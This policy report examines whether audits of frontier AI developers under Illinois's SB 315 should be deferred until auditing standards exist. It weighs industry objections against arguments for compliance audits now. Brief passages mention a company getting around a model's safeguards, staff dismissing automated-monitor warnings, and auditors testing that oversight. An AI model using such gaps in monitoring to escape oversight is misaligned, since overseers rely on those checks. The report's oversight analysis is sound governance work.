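| FRONTIER Act (introduced) | Passage by Congress | Independent audits | The dates set in any final law | State laws |
| OpenAI blueprint (proposal) | Building CAISI's capacity | Mandatory evaluation | A finding that CAISI has the capacity | State laws and voluntary testing |
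| Anthropic proposal (proposal) | Passage of a law | Tests that can block release | The terms of that law | State laws and voluntary testing |
| White House accord (signed, voluntary) | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | An enforceable audit duty | A federal law | The companies' promises and state laws |
| Anthropic and OpenAI pledges (voluntary) | Outside evaluators inside the companies | An enforceable right of access | A federal or state law | The pledges themselves and state laws |

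## Is deferring frontier AI audits justified?

When Illinois lawmakers set a date for auditing frontier AI developers, several technology trade groups asked them to wait. The sceptics' reasons combine into one argument. Nobody has agreed on methods or standards for auditing frontier AI, and nobody certifies the auditors. Audits without these would give false assurance or lock in bad practice. If officials could also block a model's release, they would have no criteria for approving one. The methods should therefore come before the audits.

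Few people hold every part of this view. The trade groups mainly cite the lack of standards and auditors. Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House staffer, makes the arguments about bad practice and arbitrary refusals, but he supports some audits now.

### Missing standards and auditors

Amy Bos of NetChoice, a trade association that campaigns for free enterprise online, testified to an Illinois House committee on 26 May 2026 that SB 315 would require companies to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards" or risk fines of up to $3 million (Bos, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). Ten days later, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked the governor to veto the bill. In *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), CCIA said the state should first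 establish whether credible auditors exist, what standards they would apply, how to keep them consistent and accountable, and whether they need licences. Chamber of Progress, another technology group, also called the audits premature, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

The groups are right that no recognised body licenses frontier AI auditors. The Illinois law also leaves a gap by requiring "generally accepted auditing standards" without naming anyone to write them for AI. Bos objected in her own veto request that the bill contained no pathway or timeline for building what the auditors would need.

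The claim that auditors do not exist is overstated. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at their lowest assurance level. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which supported the bill, told WIRED that people broadly expected developers to be able to use the four big accounting firms (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, 2026). He thought developers might also turn to smaller research groups such as METR and Transluce. The law lets an audit firm hire outside experts, so one audit could combine the accounting firms' skill in sampling records and testing internal controls with the research groups' knowledge of the models.

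The trade groups also ask for more than this audit needs. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as a check of the company's compliance with the Act and its internal controls for compliance. An auditor can do most of that work without knowing how often a capability test misses a dangerous ability. A lack of test methods is a much better reason to defer an adequacy audit.

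CCIA cited Virginia and Connecticut as examples of states that first assess whether independent verification is workable. But according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Connecticut has enacted a multi-year pilot in which officials may approve up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help companies in court. The pilot lets the state study independent verification while auditors carry it out.

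### False assurance and bad practice

Bos warned that an audit against undefined terms would become "theater". The bill referred to "unreasonable catastrophic risk", and she asked whether a 0.1% chance was reasonable, or 0.01%. An auditor cannot answer that even with a better test, because a test can estimate the chance of harm, but somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Lawmakers could set that limit now, or leave the question out of the audit.

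The damage from a false sense of safety depends on what a clean report allows a developer to do. A weak audit could be worse than none if a clean report gave the developer a defence in court or led staff to relax a safeguard. In Illinois, a clean report does neither automatically. Before the law passed, the Consumer Technology Association objected that the bill lacked a clear safe harbour, meaning protection from liability for companies that comply (CTA, 2026). Such protection would have made a poor audit much more dangerous to the public. Auditors can also reduce the risk by stating how much access they had and what they could have missed.

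Ball worries that officials would choose the wrong standards. He wrote in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, in early 2026, that government standards for frontier AI would probably make safety practice worse. Early drafts of the California and New York laws had included audits but did not specify who would do them or who would judge the auditors. He thought it was "probably for the better" that legislators removed these clauses, but added that "a premature idea is not a bad idea" and expected the right time to come within a year or two.

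The case of the diesel generators supports Ball's warning about standards. American licence conditions required cold fast starts that wore out the engines, and the NRC took seven years after its 1977 guidance to propose changes. However, those conditions specified the exact test to run. The Illinois law does not prescribe any test of a model, so it can do little to lock in a bad one.

In *What Should Be Done*, published in Hyperdimensional in June 2026, Ball called for audits of whether developers follow their own frameworks. He accepted that checking a company against its own rules was open to criticism, but argued that nobody yet knows how to write excellent rules, that developers are best placed to write good ones, and that auditors working closely with them could arrive at best practices within a few years. Ball was about to join OpenAI, which the audits would cover. He was also an unpaid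 adviser to AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits, and held a small stake in an AI insurance start-up. These interests are some reason for caution, but his argument does not depend on them.

Jonathan Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania worries that the modest requirements in the Illinois bill could get "locked in as the long-term norm" (quoted in Schweikert 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*). A compliance audit could contribute to this if legislators treat it as proof that a company is safe and stop asking whether the company's rules are good enough.

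### Release decisions without criteria

Ball's strongest complaint is about the federal government's control over releases. An executive order of June 2026 set up an officially voluntary testing programme, but Ball thinks it became a licensing system because officials restricted Anthropic's Fable and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. No one knew what a developer had to show to get a model approved, so he predicted that officials would refuse every request until they had a safety standard. The delays are expensive because a developer recovers much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up.

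Sexton (2026) gives more detail on the Fable case in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way. On 12 June the government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to the model worldwide, after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had not taken part in earlier evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision or saying what had changed. Sexton considered OpenAI's GPT-5.5 similarly capable, but the government issued no such order for it.

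Ball had feared that officials would refuse forever. They eventually lifted the restrictions, but the reversal supports his complaint that their decisions were arbitrary. It also weakens the argument for waiting, because the government blocked a model even without a validated method, and officials improvised instead. Sexton therefore wants a mandatory review before release.

An audit that only produces a report avoids most of this problem, because a company that disagrees can publish a response and keep selling the model. Errors do more harm when an audit decides whether a model can be released, so it is reasonable to defer that kind of audit if it would rely on tests of a model's hidden tendencies.

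### What an audit of a vague framework reveals

A compliance audit's main weakness is that it depends on what the company promised. The NYU Stern centre supports the Illinois law, but points out that several developers' frameworks contain commitments too vague to audit. One example is "we may also solicit external expert input", which a developer can meet without consulting anyone.

Anthropic's reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings raised by automated monitors. Suppose a developer's framework covers such warnings. If it says staff "may" review them, an auditor has nothing to check. If it says they "will", a quick glance at each warning might be enough to comply. If it promises that a second person will recheck one in twenty dismissed warnings every month, the auditor can count the rechecks and repeat some of them. If 10% of the dismissals were wrong, an auditor who rechecked 50 at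 random would have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.9⁵⁰).

Requiring audits could make companies' frameworks vaguer, because a company can fail only on commitments specific enough to break. The proposed remedies don't require validated tests of models. NYU Stern suggests that the Illinois emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves, and that other states set standards for the frameworks. Auditors could also publish a list of the commitments they found too vague to check.

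Even an imperfect auditor could settle disputes that currently have no independent judge. OpenAI's first release after California's transparency rules took effect was GPT-5.3-Codex. Within 24 hours, the Midas Project, an AI safety group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law and could owe millions of dollars. Ball did not take a side but pointed out that OpenAI now had a legal duty to follow an ambiguous policy and that no trusted institution could say whether it had complied. An auditor might at least have established what OpenAI did before the release.

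### Whether a deadline creates auditors

Supporters of the Illinois law argue that requiring audits from a fixed date will create the auditors the law needs. Some evidence suggests that the problem is a lack of demand. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, a panel summary from a non-profit that promotes independent verification, reports that companies' demand for assurance services is still too low and that investors hesitate to fund a market that has not shown it can grow. A commentary in Fortune (2026) predicts that a federal mandate would turn verification into a field of its own, with engineers, auditors and eventually insurers.

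The Illinois duty alone would not be enough to create a profession. If five developers each paid $1 million a year, the total would cover about 20 specialists at $250,000 each, before any other costs, which would be a useful addition to a field of a few hundred people.

Past deadlines have had mixed results. EDF developed a better ultrasonic method quickly when idle reactors were costing it money. The EPA missed its 1999 deadline for hormone screening by ten years, and Europe's standards bodies were not ready for the AI Act's original date of August 2026. A deadline seems to work best when the people who must develop the method lose something if the method is late. In Illinois, developers face a fine if they have no audit, so they have a reason to help auditors get started, but less reason to help write strict standards.

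The timetable is reasonable for a compliance audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* puts the time for building expertise, from the bill's passage to the first audits, at roughly a year and a half. Legislators had already moved the date from 2027 to 2028, and had added auditor qualifications after the Senate's Republican leader objected that his next-door neighbour could do the job. That would be far too little time to validate tests of hidden behaviour. American nuclear engineers took about five years just to turn draft qualification rules for weld inspectors into published ones.

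Trade groups had made the same objection three years earlier. In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked the public how to make AI accountable. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) records that TechNet, an industry group, considered it "premature to mandate independent third-party auditing". An association of human resources executives objected that there were no mature standards for judging bias. NTIA acknowledged the lack of standards and the costs, but concluded that requirements would encourage stronger evaluation. TechNet's representative raised the objection again in May 2026, telling Illinois senators that national standards and certifications were missing.

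If standards are still missing after three years without a mandate, waiting has not been a reliable way to get them. Still, the objection may have been correct both times it was raised, and the 2023 consultation covered many kinds of AI besides frontier models. The trade groups could make their position easier to test by naming a standard, and the body behind it, that would be enough for them to accept an audit. CCIA's four questions for the state come close to this, but CCIA sets no date for answering them.

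### Auditors who compete for clients

Under the model Fathom prefers, described in its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government sets safety outcomes and licenses competing organisations to verify them, and developers choose whether to take part. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, policy analyst Keller Scholl expects these organisations to compete on speed and cost while doing the minimum the government requires, a problem that better test methods would not solve.

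He compares them to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency refused a top rating, a bank could go to another. The government certified the agencies, but any penalty for bad ratings was years away and too small to threaten them, while being strict would have lost them business at once. More recently, the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000.

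Suppose an AI auditor earns $1 million a year from a client that would leave if the auditor were strict. If a lax audit has a 10% chance of leading to a $745,000 fine, the expected penalty is $74,500, far less than one year's fee. The fine would have to exceed $10 million for the expected penalty to exceed that fee. Losing other clients would add to the penalty, as it did for Arthur Andersen after Enron collapsed. But there are only a few frontier developers to work for, so auditors can hardly afford to lose one.

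Validated methods would help a little. If a good auditor should find nine out of ten planted flaws, a regulator could plant some and see which auditors report them. But a developer could still choose the auditor who asks the fewest questions about everything else. Deferring audits would not solve that problem, so Scholl's objection is a reason to change how companies choose auditors.

The state could assign auditors at random. Scholl points out that this would remove the competition that is supposed to make auditors improve their methods. Losing that competition is a serious drawback when the methods are immature, but it matters less for a compliance audit, which relies more on careful checking than on invention. Illinois could assign auditors for compliance audits and leave developers free to hire others for experimental tests.

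AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that whoever assesses the risk loses money if they get it wrong. However, the Fortune commentary says that insurers have no trusted independent basis for judging catastrophic risks, so they would probably need audits first. Insurers also have little reason to care about losses above their policy limits, which include losses from the worst disasters.

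Non-profit auditors can depend on developers too. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The investigators used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. Neither fact shows that METR's conclusions were wrong, but an investigator should not need a company's help to pay for an inquiry into it.

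### Cancelling state laws too early

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology is more worried that Congress might cancel state laws on frontier safety before a federal system is ready to replace them. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) reviews OpenAI's federal blueprint provision by provision. The blueprint would replace the state laws with a national system, but that system depends on evaluation methods, definitions and certified assessors that will take years to develop. Congress can cancel the state laws with one vote.

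OpenAI could reply that the blueprint calls for overriding the states "with this comprehensive federal framework in place". But Congress could treat a framework as in place once it has passed a law, even if no working evaluator exists yet. As an example of how long implementation can take, Khan cites a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. Meanwhile, California's frontier AI law is already in force and carries penalties.

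Congress could avoid the gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal evaluator completed a set number of assessments. Developers, who want a single national standard, would then gain from helping the evaluator get ready. This would reverse the incentive in the European Commission's proposed readiness trigger. Congress would still need an objective count of completed assessments, because officials under pressure might declare the system ready too soon.

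Khan also asks why the United States should build a private audit industry for roughly five developers. Private assessors are useful when a government has too many assessments to handle itself. With so few companies, government assessors might start sooner, and they would not depend on the developers for fees. Ball disagrees because he thinks private bodies could pay experts more, buy computing power faster and win more trust abroad.

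CAISI, the obvious federal assessor, had a budget of $15 million when Sexton wrote, compared with the $100 million a year that he and others recommend. Five audits at $1 million each would use a third of the $15 million. Ball says that officials also fired CAISI's new head within days of hiring him, and that staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis over Anthropic's Mythos model. Government assessment would therefore have depended on an unstable agency in 2026, although it looks simpler than creating a new industry.

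### The evidence dilemma and fast-growing capabilities

In a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" between entrenching bad rules early and leaving the public exposed. They recommend early rules that produce evidence for later ones. They note that some risks that were hypothetical when California passed its law are now documented concerns, including models that exploited unknown software flaws.

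This argument is better than a simple call to wait because it doesn't rely on delay alone to produce evidence. The Consumer Technology Association asked Illinois to see how the laws in California and New York worked first. Neither state requires audits of frontier developers, so their experience could show whether published frameworks are useful but would provide little evidence of how well audits work. The first Illinois audits should be more informative, although companies can redact the published reports. They still won't show how often a model test misses a flaw, because measuring that requires trials with planted flaws.

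Rapid AI progress worsens both sides of the dilemma. Wisor told Illinois legislators that model capabilities double every four months. Recent estimates give a similar doubling time for the length of tasks models can complete, but nobody has shown that danger grows at the same rate.

If danger grew that fast, waiting would quickly become more harmful. In the invented inspection example at the start of this report, a crude test was worth using if the proven one was more than sixteen months away. If the failure rate doubled every four months, the break-even wait would fall to just under eight months. But new models may also be harder to test. If the crude test's detection rate halved every four months, the two changes would cancel out and the break-even wait would return to sixteen months, before counting the cost of testing each new model.

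Fast growth in capabilities can also make a test obsolete before scientists finish validating it. Suppose validation takes twelve months, and the test stays reliable until capabilities have doubled twice since validation began. If capabilities double every year, the test stays reliable for twelve months after validation ends. If they double every four months, it becomes unreliable after eight months, four months before validation ends. Auditors who had to wait for full validation would then never use the test. Quick trials repeated on each generation of models would be more useful than one long trial.

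Ball makes a similar point about standards, warning in June that a standard written the next day might be irrelevant by September. He therefore wants auditors to examine the company rather than each model. Future models might change daily or differ for every user, but questions about who can approve a release or override a safeguard should stay relevant for longer. Even so, at Wisor's rate, capabilities would grow eightfold between annual audits, so auditors would need to check some records continuously or return after a major release.

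There is therefore a good case for deferring release gates and for deferring adequacy audits whose verdicts would depend on unproven tests. The case for deferring compliance audits is weak, because they can begin with the methods auditors already have.

### How to tell sequencing from postponement

There are five observable signs that a deferral is likely to end: a date for the duty, someone funded and responsible for developing the missing method, interim measures, partial checks during the wait, and a consequence if the work is late. The table applies these signs to the Illinois law, NetChoice's request for a study first, and OpenAI's blueprint.

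| Sign | Illinois law | NetChoice's request | OpenAI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 January 2028 | None; audits follow a study and the development of standards | None for mandatory evaluations |
| Funded owner of the method | None named | None named | CAISI, if Congress funds it |
| Interim measures | Incident reports and whistleblower protection, probably from 2027 | The rest of the bill, if legislators removed only the audit | Transparency and incident reports, but no state laws on the same risks |
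| Partial checks during the wait | None required | None | Annual compliance audits |
| Consequence for lateness | Fines for developers without an audit | None | Developers may release models that CAISI has not finished evaluating |

NetChoice's request lacks four of the five signs. The trade group may sincerely want good standards, but if nobody produced any, its members could avoid audits indefinitely. The Illinois law does better, although it doesn't make anyone responsible for the audit standards. OpenAI's blueprint names who is responsible and includes compliance audits, but it lets developers benefit when CAISI is late.

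Interim measures are the least contested sign that a deferral is justified. Khan found broader agreement on incident reporting than on anything else in the federal proposals she compared, though people still disagree about which incidents count. OpenAI and Anthropic supported partial checks by endorsing the Illinois bill, but the main trade groups opposed its audits. Some checks have already begun without a law requiring them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI tested a Google DeepMind model without showing Google the test prompts, which keeps them out of the developer's training data.

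The dates are more contested. Bos considers the 2028 date impossible to meet, and a fixed date can push standards bodies to skip steps. The choice of CAISI as owner is also disputed, because it would develop its methods with the companies it measures. Khan warns that whoever defines how a danger is measured also decides what counts as dangerous. She accepts that the government needs the companies' expertise, but wants published methods, independent validation and a public body with the final say.

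People disagree most about who should bear the consequences when an assessment is late. Automatic release, as in OpenAI's blueprint, protects companies from delays at an underfunded agency. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead, so that CAISI could finish its work without holding a model back indefinitely. Illinois makes the developer bear the consequences, which would be unfair to a company that honestly tried to find a qualified auditor and failed. The state could grant such a company a short extension if it published a record of its search and accepted a narrower check in the meantime.
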